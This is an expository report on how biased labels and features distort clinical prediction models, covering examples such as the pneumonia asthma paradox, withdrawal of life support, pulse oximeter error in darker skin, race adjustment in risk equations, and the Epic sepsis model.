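*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the project, adds that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. Patients who arrive early in the illness may therefore be in less danger, even without intensive care. Records of deaths alone can't show how much of the low risk came from early arrival and how much from treatment.

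Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one of the project's datasets, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But the team chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had also linked asthma to lower risk, but the team could see the weight on asthma and change it. They knew ways to correct the neural network's asthma error too, but they worried because they could not see what else it had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also get unusually intensive care and so appear to be at low risk.

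Caruana and colleagues later analyzed the project's data on 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom had died, with a newer kind of model that shows the effect of each feature as a graph. It reached an AUC of 0.857, and asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect the same cause. They suggest that experts remove such a graph from the model or redraw it by hand. Removing it sets the effect of asthma to zero, which is still too low if asthma is dangerous, and related features such as wheezing may still carry part of the pattern. An expert who redraws the graph has to supply a risk that the data do not contain.

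### Deaths after doctors withdraw life support

Ending a treatment can also cause the event that a model is supposed to predict. Many people resuscitated after a cardiac arrest remain in a coma. If the chance of recovery seems negligible, doctors may withdraw life support, and the patient dies without anyone knowing whether they would have woken up. Shen, Elmer and Chen (2023), in *Neurological Prognostication of Post-Cardiac-Arrest Coma Patients Using EEG Data*, cite a figure that 48% of deaths follow such a withdrawal.

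Suppose a test predicts that 100 comatose patients will not recover, but 5 of them would have recovered with longer support. If doctors withdraw support from all 100, all 100 die and the test appears never to have been wrong. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* warns that these hidden errors enter the data that researchers use to refine the test, so a new algorithm learns the old pattern of judgement. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls a prophecy "transformative" if it changes the outcome and "operative" if it changes only how the outcome comes about. In this example, the prophecy is transformative for the 5 and operative for the other 95, but all 100 have the same label.

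Doctors sometimes limit treatment before the outlook is clear. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* reports that doctors limited treatment early for about a third of the patients whose prognosis was still indeterminate.

The recovery rate in a dataset depends heavily on how a developer counts these patients. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 comatose patients at one centre. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, while 340 had a clearly poor outcome, meaning brain death or discharge without regaining consciousness. The other 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or died from organ failure or another arrest when limits on treatment may have contributed. The recovery rate is 26% if a developer counts all 1,431 as poor outcomes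 and 65% if the developer leaves them out. Leaving them out also produces a model for patients whose life support will not be withdrawn, and doctors don't know in advance who those patients are.

Elmer and colleagues asked 38 experts to review the uncertain cases, in groups of three or four, and estimate each patient's chance of recovery with continued support. In 64% of cases, at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more, and in the other 36%, everyone in the group put it below 1%. Everyone in the group put it at 1% or more in 16% of all cases.

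Most of these patients would probably have died or stayed unconscious anyway, since at least one expert estimated a chance of recovery of 10% or more in only 14% of cases. If the average chance was 2%, about 29 more people would have recovered, a small addition to the 620 who did. But doctors decide whether to continue treatment when the predicted chance is close to zero, and an error of 2 percentage points can then change their decision.

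The experts' estimates are also uncertain. The experts knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic, and they had learned to judge such cases in a system where withdrawal hides mistakes. However, a case counted towards the 64% even if only one expert in the group was optimistic.

Shen and colleagues model withdrawal as a separate event that competes with waking up and with dying of other causes. They point out that predicting withdrawal would only show how physicians decided in the past, so their classifier estimates the chance of waking for a patient whose support continues. It still learns this largely from patients whom doctors chose to keep on support. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. Giving those outcomes no weight would exclude the patients entirely and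 cause the distortion already described.

### Risk under usual care and risk without treatment

A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient would ideally know the patient's risk both with and without the treatment. van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, call these potential risks. A model that ignores treatment instead estimates the risk "under current care", which holds only as long as doctors keep treating similar patients as they did in the training data. In the example of two groups, the potential risks are 40% and 20% for everyone, but the risks under current care are 24% in one group and 32% in the other.

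Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, calls this mismatch target specification bias. It arises when the label differs from the quantity decision-makers have in mind. In the pneumonia project, the deaths were presumably counted correctly, so better record-keeping would not have helped. The doctors wanted to know who would die if all patients received the same care, which no hospital can record.

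Tal separates this bias from the use of a proxy such as health costs, because it remains even when the label and the target are the same kind of outcome, here deaths. The term still overlaps with label bias as this report defines it. One of Tal's examples is skin cancer, which doctors diagnose later in Black patients, so some patients who have the disease are recorded as not having it.

More data from the same hospital would not expose the problem, because its doctors would keep treating asthmatics the same way. Checking that the model performs equally well in each group would not expose it either. Tal compares addressing the problem to measuring time. The official second is defined by a caesium atom free of all outside influences, which no laboratory can produce, so physicists estimate how far each atomic clock departs from the ideal. Similarly, clinicians and developers would have to state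 which conditions they want to hold equal and then study how real care departs from them.

The comparison is useful but limited, because physicists agree on the definition of a second, whereas "the same care" could mean care at home, on a ward or in intensive care, and an asthmatic patient's risk differs in each. The relevant risk for the decision in the pneumonia project was the risk at home. Tal accepts that patients, doctors and insurers may specify the target differently and says they need to be consulted.

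Van Geloven and colleagues show that the obvious remedies also fail, including adding treatment as a feature. PREDICT, a New Zealand model based on more than 400,000 people, estimates the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease and includes use of blood pressure medication as a feature. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes, takes the medication and has a systolic pressure of 120, it gives a risk of 15%. If a doctor changes the medication entry to "no", the predicted risk falls to 11%, although stopping the drug would not make her safer. The prediction falls because people who take the medication are more likely to have had high blood pressure for years, and the model has no feature for an earlier diagnosis.

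Training only on untreated people would again give a figure of around 11%, because untreated people are healthier to begin with. Training only on treated people has the opposite weakness. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes of ECMO, in which a machine takes over the work of the heart or lungs. All 58 included only patients who had received ECMO, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide who should receive it.

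Ignoring treatment is no safer, because it can make a patient's risk without treatment look too low. QRISK3, which British general practitioners use when deciding whether to offer statins, predicts cardiovascular disease over ten years. Its developers did not account for people starting statins during those years. A patient may therefore have a low score because similar people took statins, and the doctor may then use that score to decide against prescribing them.

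### When usual-care risk is the right target

A hospital needs estimates of risk under usual care for planning. If a manager wants to know how many intensive care beds the hospital will need next week, the right label is the number of transfers, including unnecessary ones. If a patient's treatment is already settled and they ask about the likely course of their illness, they also need a prediction that includes the effects of treatment. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, make a similar exception for models that only estimate risk and do not influence treatment.

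The usual-care risk can also suit a decision about adding a service. If a hospital is about to introduce follow-up calls and nobody in the training data received one, the usual-care risk is the risk without a call. The hospital can use it to find patients who are in danger despite their current treatment. But as van Geloven and colleagues caution, a high risk under current care does not show that doing more would help. Once the calls begin, new records will include their effects, and a model trained on them will no longer predict the risk without a call.

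### How a deployed model changes later labels

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when a model can harm patients and still pass a check of its accuracy after deployment. Their example is radiotherapy to relieve symptoms in people with terminal cancer. A hospital that has treated everyone wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it builds a model to predict six-month survival and treats only those with a good prognosis. The model gives a poor prognosis to patients with fast-growing tumours. However, those tumours respond best to radiation, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients whom it helps most.

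In a hypothetical group of 200 patients, 100 have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When all receive radiotherapy, 60 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 with fast-growing tumours survive six months. A model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate then has an AUC of 0.60, counting tied pairs as half. If the hospital stops treating fast-growing tumours and only 20 of those patients survive six months, the AUC rises to 0.71. The model appears to have improved because 20 more patients died.

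Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than before. Their proofs assume that the model uses one yes-or-no feature, doctors previously treated everybody or nobody, the new rule treats only patients above a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. Under these assumptions, if doctors used to treat everyone, the treatment helps everyone, and the new rule reserves it for patients with a good prognosis, the model is always both harmful and self-fulfilling, however accurate it was before deployment.

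A fall in AUC can also mean that treatment is working. Suppose that without a preventive drug, 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients have a heart attack. A model that sorts patients into these two groups has an AUC of 0.70. If doctors then give the drug to the high-risk patients and it halves their heart attacks, the AUC falls to 0.60 because the two groups' heart attack rates are closer. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the pressure stays up, and the warning looks like a false alarm.

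In the simple setting, whether a change in AUC is good or bad depends on two facts about treatment.

| Whom doctors treat under the model | Whom doctors treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
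| Patients at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, without assuming extreme treatment effects.

In the radiotherapy example, by contrast, a calibration check would reveal a change, because the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, either nobody's treatment changed or the change had no effect on the outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions, but it can still be useful when treatment has side effects or is expensive. If radiotherapy had not improved survival in fast-growing tumours, the model would have stayed calibrated, and using it would have spared those patients the side effects.

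The usual response to poor calibration is to retrain the model, which can make matters worse. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. The model predicts 9% survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so they do not get ECMO, and they die. After retraining on these deaths, the model predicts 0%. Better ECMO machines might by then save some of these patients, but the hospital cannot find out because it no longer gives them ECMO.

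Doctors rarely treat everyone or no one, and van Amsterdam and colleagues leave mixed policies to later work, but the loop can still occur under such policies. In the earlier example, the two groups had recorded risks of 24% and 32%. If the hospital now treats only patients with a predicted risk below 30%, everyone in group 1 gets treatment and nobody in group 2 does, so the recorded risks become 20% and 40%. With groups of equal size, the AUC rises from 0.55 to 0.62. The 8-point gap, which came entirely from unequal treatment, has grown to 20 points, and a retrained model would reproduce the larger gap.

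Because changes in accuracy are hard to interpret, both teams recommend cluster-randomised trials, in which some doctors, units or hospitals get the model and others do not. Comparing their patients' outcomes shows whether the model helped. These trials are expensive and can take years, and Balcarcel and colleagues acknowledge that patients and clinical practice may have changed by the time the results arrive.

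## Errors in the features a model uses

Even if every outcome is recorded correctly, errors in a model's inputs can make its estimate of a patient's risk wrong. A device may be less accurate for some patients than for others, and patients may not know which illnesses run in their family. Some features also reflect what a doctor suspected, which improves predictions on old records but may be of little use to the next doctor.

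### Oxygen readings in patients with darker skin

A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a finger, that estimates the oxygen saturation of arterial blood from the light passing through the tissue. Skin pigment absorbs some of that light. Measuring saturation directly requires an arterial blood sample, so clinicians mostly rely on the oximeter. Models that predict deterioration commonly use its reading as a feature.

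In 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with blood samples taken within ten minutes of them. They selected readings of 92% to 96%, which tend to reassure staff, and counted how often the blood sample showed a true oxygen saturation below 88%. Doctors call this occult hypoxaemia, a lack of oxygen that the oximeter does not detect.

| Patients | Occult hypoxaemia, Black patients | Occult hypoxaemia, White patients |
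|---|---|---|
| Adults receiving oxygen at the University of Michigan | 88 of 749 measurements (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 (3.6%) |
| Intensive care patients at 178 hospitals | 160 of 939 (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 (6.2%) |

These pairs exist only because a doctor ordered an arterial sample. If doctors sometimes order one because they distrust the oximeter, the rates are higher than they would be among patients in general, though this alone would not explain the difference between the groups.

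Most later studies found a difference in the same direction. In *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, the rate of occult hypoxaemia was 9.6% for Black children and 5.8% for White children. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* lists studies in which occult hypoxaemia was two or three times as common in Black patients, a study of infants with a much smaller gap (9.2% against 7.7%), and one exception to the pattern. According to *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, nearly all the recent studies pooled devices from several manufacturers, so they do not show that every oximeter has the fault. It also cites a study of COVID-19 patients where the overestimate was largest in Asian patients (5.8%), followed by Black (3.9%) and White patients (2.4%).

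The error also affects severity scores. Britain's National Early Warning Score adds 3 points for a saturation of 91% or less, enough to prompt an urgent review, but only 1 point for 94% or 95%. A patient with a true saturation of 91% whose oximeter shows 94% scores 1 instead of 3. In sleep studies, clinicians often use oxygen readings to judge the severity of sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports research in which oxygen-based scoring identified about 20% fewer airflow-defined breathing events in Black participants than in White ones. If a developer used that severity score as the outcome, the device error would become label bias.

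It is less clear how much harm the error causes. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a review that pools earlier studies, finds that patients with occult hypoxaemia fairly consistently do worse than others. But it finds insufficient evidence to conclude firmly whether the racial difference in readings leads to a racial difference in outcomes.

Adding race to a model would correct only part of the error. In the study of children, oximeters overestimated saturation by an average of 4.3 percentage points in Black patients and 3.5 in White patients, but the errors had a standard deviation of 5 points in both groups. A model that includes race can adjust for the 0.8-point difference between the averages, but not for the much larger errors in individual readings. Race is also a crude substitute for skin colour, which hospitals rarely record. *Racial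 bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* reports that readings for Black veterans on general wards were less precise as well as more biased.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to recommend that manufacturers test an oximeter on at least ten people, including at least two people with dark skin, or 15% of the group. In draft guidance in January 2025, it proposed testing on at least 150 people with a range of skin tones. The FDA has since cleared new products, including a Medtronic processor and a Philips sensor, whose makers say they perform consistently across skin tones. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) gives the sensor's root-mean-square error, which combines bias and scatter, as 1.6%.

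Such a figure is reassuring only if it holds for each skin tone. If 15% of test readings had an error of 3% and the rest had an error of 1.2%, the overall figure would still be 1.6%. Better devices also don't correct old records. A model trained on readings from older oximeters may be less accurate with readings from new ones, because the same reading can correspond to a different true oxygen level.

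### How noise shifts risk between groups

Imprecise readings cause a problem even if they are right on average. Suppose that risk rises by β for each unit of a true measurement X, and the record contains X plus a random error. In a linear model with this one feature,

learned slope = β × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the true values have a standard deviation of 10, errors with a standard deviation of 5 reduce the learned slope to 80% of β, and errors with a standard deviation of 10 reduce it to 50%. The lower slope suits the noisy data, because extreme readings are partly luck. With the larger errors, patients whose reading is 20 above average are typically only 10 above average in reality. But if one group's readings are noisier and the model has a single slope for everyone, that slope will be too steep for the noisier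 group and too shallow for the other.

The usual error in a yes-or-no feature, such as a family history of a disease, is an omission. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 20% of the people in each have a parent with the disease. Those people have a 10% risk of the disease, and everyone else has a 5% risk. The records note the family history of everyone who has one in group 1, but of only half of those who have one in group 2.

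| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with a recorded family history | 20% | 10% |
| True risk of people without a recorded history | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Predicted risk for these people, without group in the model | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| True average risk of the whole group | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Predicted average risk of the whole group | 6.2% | 5.8% |

The model gives group 2 a lower average risk than group 1, although the groups are equally likely to fall ill. A record of "no family history" is weaker evidence of low risk in group 2, and a model without group membership can't account for this difference. As with the missing diabetes codes, adding group membership and letting the weight of family history differ between groups corrects the averages, but not the predictions for people whose parent's illness is missing from the records.

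### Family history and colorectal cancer

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) tested this idea in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, using data from the Southern Community Cohort Study. The cohort was recruited in twelve southeastern US states between 2002 and 2009, mainly at community health centres. They analysed 53,805 Black and 24,031 White participants aged 40 to 74 who had never had colorectal cancer. The outcome was a colorectal cancer diagnosis within ten years, identified from follow-up surveys, state cancer registries or death records.

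At enrolment, 5.9% of Black and 8.4% of White participants reported a parent or sibling with colorectal cancer. Another 7.2% of Black and 4.4% of White participants did not know their family history of the disease. Yet Black participants developed the cancer slightly more often (1.5% against 1.3%), even though they were younger on average. The researchers took this as a sign that family history was less reliably recorded for Black participants.

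They then measured how well a reported family history predicted cancer in each group, adjusting for age. It raised the odds of cancer among White participants (odds ratio 1.74, 95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.38) but made no detectable difference among Black participants (odds ratio 0.98, 0.72 to 1.29).

They then compared two prediction models that both used age, sex, family history, earlier screening and habits such as smoking. The second model also included race and let the weight of family history differ for Black participants. With the other features equal, Black participants without a reported family history had 38% higher odds of cancer than White participants without one. The model without race predicted too little cancer in Black participants and too much in White participants, and adding race improved calibration for both groups.

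| | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, Black participants | 0.608 | 0.611 |
| AUC, White participants | 0.612 | 0.613 |
| AUC, all participants | 0.606 | 0.613 |
| Black participants among the half with the highest predicted risk | 66.1% | 74.4% |

Both models ranked individuals poorly, so the gain in AUC matters little. The last row matters more, because doctors may offer screening based on such a ranking. Black participants made up 69% of the sample and, judging by the published rates, about 72% of those who developed cancer. The model without race selected too few Black participants. The pattern was similar in the top quarter, tenth and hundredth of predicted risk.

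Missing reports alone probably do not explain why family history failed to predict cancer in Black participants. Most people recorded without a family history truly have none, so those with an unreported history raise the group's average risk only slightly. If a true family history doubles the risk, and 10% of the people recorded without one have one, the risk ratio in the records falls only from 2 to 1.82. It would fall to 1.29, the top of the confidence interval for Black participants, only if 55% of those recorded without a family history had one. Wrong "yes" answers, such as reporting a relative who had a different cancer, would weaken the link much faster. Zink and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of misreporting may contribute. Their results held when they coded "don't know" differently, defined the outcome differently, and added income, education and insurance to the model.

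It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from correcting for data quality. About 94% of Black participants reported no family history, and for them the second model mainly added a higher baseline risk. Zink and colleagues attribute that higher risk to several causes, including access to care, screening and the environment. Their comparison is therefore stronger evidence for including race in this model than for their explanation of why it helped.

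### The dispute over race in clinical algorithms

Many older medical formulas include race, and several medical organisations have removed it since 2020. The best-known case is the kidney equations. Laboratories use creatinine, a waste product of muscle, to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood. Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, explain that the equations raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16%, on the theory that these patients had more muscle. In the United States, patients can start accumulating time on the kidney transplant waiting list once their filtration rate falls to 20. A Black patient with an unadjusted estimate of 18 would get an adjusted one of about 21 and could not yet start accumulating time.

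Critics argue that such corrections treat a social category as a biological one. Horsfall and colleagues trace the correction for lung capacity back to Samuel Cartwright, a plantation physician who measured lower capacity in enslaved people and presented it as evidence that they were suited to slavery. Later researchers also attributed the difference to race without properly considering malnutrition, living conditions and access to care. *In medicine, how do we machine learn anything real?* (Ghassemi and Nsoesie, 2022) gives another example, from the legal scholar Patricia Williams. An algorithm for osteoporosis care produced no recommendations for Williams while the hospital's records listed her as Black. Once she changed the entry to White, it prompted for her family history and past fractures.

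This evidence shows that some corrections rested on poor science and that the kidney correction could delay care, but not that predictions become more accurate without race. Ghassemi and Nsoesie warn that removing personal details does not make a model unbiased. They cite a model for predicting missed hospital appointments that remained biased because it still used past missed appointments, which can reflect a lack of transport or childcare.

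Defenders of including race argue that it makes predictions more accurate. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, cite studies in which a kidney equation without race underestimated filtration more in Black people than in White people. Their own study followed 4,230 patients in Southern California after surgery for colorectal cancer. Without race, the model's predictions for Black patients were too close together, so it overestimated low risks and underestimated high ones. Adding race and ethnicity changed the calibration slope for Black patients from 1.51 to 1.09, where 1 is ideal.

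Adding race had mixed effects on other measures in the study by Khor and colleagues. Doctors might reduce follow-up for patients with a predicted risk below 5%. Among patients whose cancer recurred, the share below this threshold fell from 12.0% to 9.2% for Hispanic patients, but rose from 3.1% to 7.9% for White patients. The largest gap between groups in false alarm rates grew from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points. For Black patients, the AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.76, and an overall measure of clinical benefit also fell slightly. Training a separate model for each group did not help, probably because the smaller groups had too few patients.

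In 2023, the European and American societies for lung medicine endorsed lung function equations that leave out race. Horsfall and colleagues report estimates that switching to them would shorten the wait for a lung transplant by 4.3 days for Black and Asian candidates and double the number of Black adults eligible for disability compensation. But it could disqualify more Black applicants from jobs such as firefighting. When researchers gave American surgeons hypothetical cases, the change reduced the share of Black patients they would refer for lung cancer surgery from 79% to 53%. These are estimates and hypothetical decisions, so they do not show what happened to patients.

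The two sides are partly answering different questions, since someone can reject the muscle theory and still find that an equation without race is less accurate. The effect of including race on patients also depends on the decision the model informs. The kidney correction made Black patients look healthier and so delayed their care, whereas race in the colorectal cancer model made them look more at risk and so brought them forward for screening. A 2024 literature review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality concluded that the benefits and risks of removing race depend on the clinical context.

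Zink and colleagues accept that adding race to a model can do harm when the label is biased, as with missed diagnoses. They also regard adding race as a way to cope with poor data, not a substitute for improving it. If clinics asked every patient carefully about family history, there would be less error to correct by adding race.

### What a test order reveals

Other features are accurate but measure something other than what they appear to. A white blood cell count describes the patient's blood, but a doctor's decision to order one at four in the morning is evidence of how ill the patient seemed.

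Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals over one year. After adjusting for age, sex and race, they found that having a laboratory test on record was related to being alive three years later for 233 of the 272 tests they studied. Patients who had the test were usually more likely to die, but for 22 tests they were less likely to. Those were mostly tests that doctors order at routine check-ups, such as cholesterol.

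The researchers then compared how well each test's result and the time it was ordered predicted survival. At least one of the two improved the prediction for 174 tests, and the timing was more useful than the result for 118 of these (68%). For example, 85.4% of patients with a normal white cell count at 4 am survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high one. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. Adjusting for whether the patient was in hospital removed part of the difference. Each model contained a single type of test, so timing would probably add less to a model with a patient's full record.

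Agniel and colleagues argue that whether and when doctors order a test is a useful signal that researchers should model explicitly. But its meaning depends on local habits. If a hospital moves its routine morning blood draws from 6 am to 4 am, a model trained on the old schedule will assign high risk to many stable patients. The meaning can also differ between groups. Where doctors order fewer blood cultures for Black patients than for similar White patients, a missing order is weaker evidence of health in a Black patient. A model that uses orders as a feature may then underestimate Black patients' risk, even if its training labels are perfect.

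Leaving out order times does not fully remove the signal in the pattern of testing. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, the developers filled in missing laboratory values before training, but found that the pattern remained partly accessible to the model. They ran separate analyses to measure how much the pattern contributed.

### A sepsis model before and after doctors act

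A prediction that relies on doctors' orders may come too late to help. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested this with the Epic Sepsis Model, which the medical-records company Epic supplied to hundreds of US hospitals. The model updates its score every 20 minutes, and its features include antibiotics. They evaluated it on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis.

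In 85% of the sepsis cases, a doctor had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. Kamran and colleagues treated the first such order as a sign that the doctor already suspected sepsis. They then used the highest score from each stay to calculate the model's accuracy, with and without the predictions made after that order.

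| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the criteria and before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than chance before doctors acted. Its AUC fell most when the researchers excluded predictions made after a blood culture order, and hardly at all when they excluded those made after an order for fluids.

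The orders account for only part of the decline, because a model also has less information early in a stay. The team built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The method of scoring each stay may also have lowered the figures. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours, whereas half of the other patients stayed for more than 86 hours and so had many more chances to get one high score.

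Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92 before patients met the sepsis criteria, and between 0.80 and 0.90 before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The new version still uses medications and procedures as features, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, but its accuracy seems to depend much less than the first version's did on doctors having already reacted.

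These figures call for caution because they depend on which patients were included and how predictions were counted. Following Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour and had no blood count result yet, which removed between 10% and 30% of the sepsis cases at each site. They also used the Sepsis-3 criteria, which leave out patients whose infection nobody suspected. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found an AUC of 0.86 for the second version when they took the highest score from each stay, but 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately. The lower figure is closer to the performance a nurse gets when looking at a single score.

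### Features measured only in some patients

If a model needs a test result as a feature, developers often train it only on patients who had the test. *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (Delord, 2026) studies what happens when such a model is then used for everyone. One example is the Kidney Failure Risk Equation. Its shorter version uses age, sex and the estimated filtration rate, which most patients with kidney disease have on record. A longer version adds the amount of the protein albumin in the urine, which doctors often measure only for a particular reason.

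Let X be the features available for all patients, Z the extra feature, and S = 1 if a doctor had Z measured. If the developer drops Z but trains the smaller model only on patients who had Z measured, the model estimates P(Y = 1 | X, S = 1). This can differ from P(Y = 1 | X), the risk among all patients with those features.

Whether the smaller model carries over to unmeasured patients depends on why doctors measured Z, as with models trained only on tested patients. It carries over if doctors decided using only X, however selective they were. It tends to overestimate unmeasured patients' risk if doctors responded to signs of illness that the model does not include. Unlike with models trained only on tested patients, researchers know the outcome for everyone, so they can measure the error.

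A common remedy is to fill in the missing values of Z with plausible ones, based on the measured patients with the same X. Delord proves that this reproduces the error exactly. Averaging the larger model's predictions over the filled-in values gives

Σ P(Y = 1 | X, Z = z, S = 1) × P(Z = z | X, S = 1) = P(Y = 1 | X, S = 1)

where the sum runs over all values z. The right-hand side is the smaller model's prediction. The filled-in values contain no new information about the unmeasured patients, but they make the problem harder to notice, because every patient now appears to have a complete record.

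Delord proposes four checks for routine data:

1. Test whether X predicts who had Z measured. This reveals selection, which may be harmless.
2. Test whether other recorded signs of illness also predict who had Z measured, once X is known. If they do, the model may not carry over.
3. Among measured patients, test whether Z improves the prediction of the outcome beyond X.
4. Train the smaller model on measured patients, apply it to the unmeasured ones, and compare the average predicted risk with the observed rate.

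In simulations, selecting patients for measurement based on X alone produced no error. When doctors responded to other signs of the disease, the smaller model overestimated risk in unmeasured patients by about 5 percentage points. Adding the true value of Z removed only about half of this overestimate, because Z did not capture everything the doctors had responded to.

Delord then applied the checks to 11,362 intensive care stays. Doctors measured lactate in the first 24 hours of 51% of them. Of the tested patients, 18.4% died in hospital, compared with 10.3% of the untested patients. A model trained on the tested patients, using routine features such as age, heart rate and level of consciousness, predicted that 12.3% of the untested patients would die. The routine features therefore accounted for about three quarters of the difference in death rates, but the model still overestimated deaths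 among untested patients by 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 3.17). Filling in the missing lactate values gave the same overestimate. Patients on a ventilator were more likely to have a lactate test even after adjustment for the routine features, which is the kind of selection the second check is meant to detect.

The fourth check can detect an error even if nobody recorded why doctors ordered the test, but it needs an outcome that is equally well recorded in both groups of patients, such as death in hospital. Diagnoses are often recorded less completely in patients who had fewer tests, so a correct model could appear to overestimate those patients' risk. The check also compares only averages, so it could miss errors in opposite directions among low-risk and high-risk patients.

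Delord recommends recalibrating the predictions separately for patients with and without a lactate measurement. This in effect makes the doctor's decision to order the test a feature, so the correction would stop working if the unit began to measure lactate in everyone.

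## Detecting bias when the true outcome is missing

Delord's comparison of predicted and observed deaths has no equivalent for most diagnoses, because an auditor cannot tell a healthy group from an underdiagnosed one using the records alone. Detecting label bias therefore requires either new information, such as a second measure of the disease or correct diagnoses for some patients, or an assumption about how diagnosis works.

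### Checking the model against a second proxy

Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, study what an auditor can learn from a second proxy label. A model passes their test if the second proxy is equally common in both groups at every score, meaning that the groups have the same calibration curve. Obermeyer and colleagues applied this test to the cost model, with chronic conditions as the second proxy.

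The result is useful only if the second proxy is itself unbiased. Mhasawade and colleagues define an unbiased proxy with causal graphs, assuming that the features affect the later of the two outcomes only through the earlier one. If the disease causes the proxy, as diabetes causes a high blood sugar reading, the proxy is unbiased when equally sick people have the same chance of a positive reading in both groups. If the proxy comes before the true outcome, as narrowed arteries come before a heart attack, it is unbiased when people with equally narrowed arteries have the same risk of a heart attack in both groups.

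| Second proxy | If the model fails on the proxy | If the model passes on the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, caused by the disease | It also fails on the true outcome | It passes on the true outcome if the proxy is informative enough |
| Unbiased, comes before the true outcome | It fails on the true outcome only under further assumptions | It also passes on the true outcome |
| Biased | Nothing follows | It fails on the true outcome, under further assumptions |

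A biased risk score can pass an audit when the proxy for the true outcome is noisy. Suppose that among patients with a certain score, 20% of group 1 and 30% of group 2 are ill. A test that detects 90% of sick people and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones would be positive in 22% of group 1 and 30.5% of group 2. A test that detects 60% of sick people and wrongly flags 40% of healthy ones would be positive in 44% of group 1 and 46% of group 2. With a few hundred patients at that score, an auditor would probably miss the 2-point gap.

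The researchers simulated 10,000 people with one biased and two unbiased proxies, all caused by the true outcome, and trained separate models on the true outcome and on each proxy. The model trained on the biased proxy passed a bias audit against that proxy but failed against the true outcome and both unbiased proxies. The failure was easier to see with the less noisy unbiased proxy. The model trained on the true outcome failed against the biased proxy, so an auditor who trusted that proxy would have rejected the best model.

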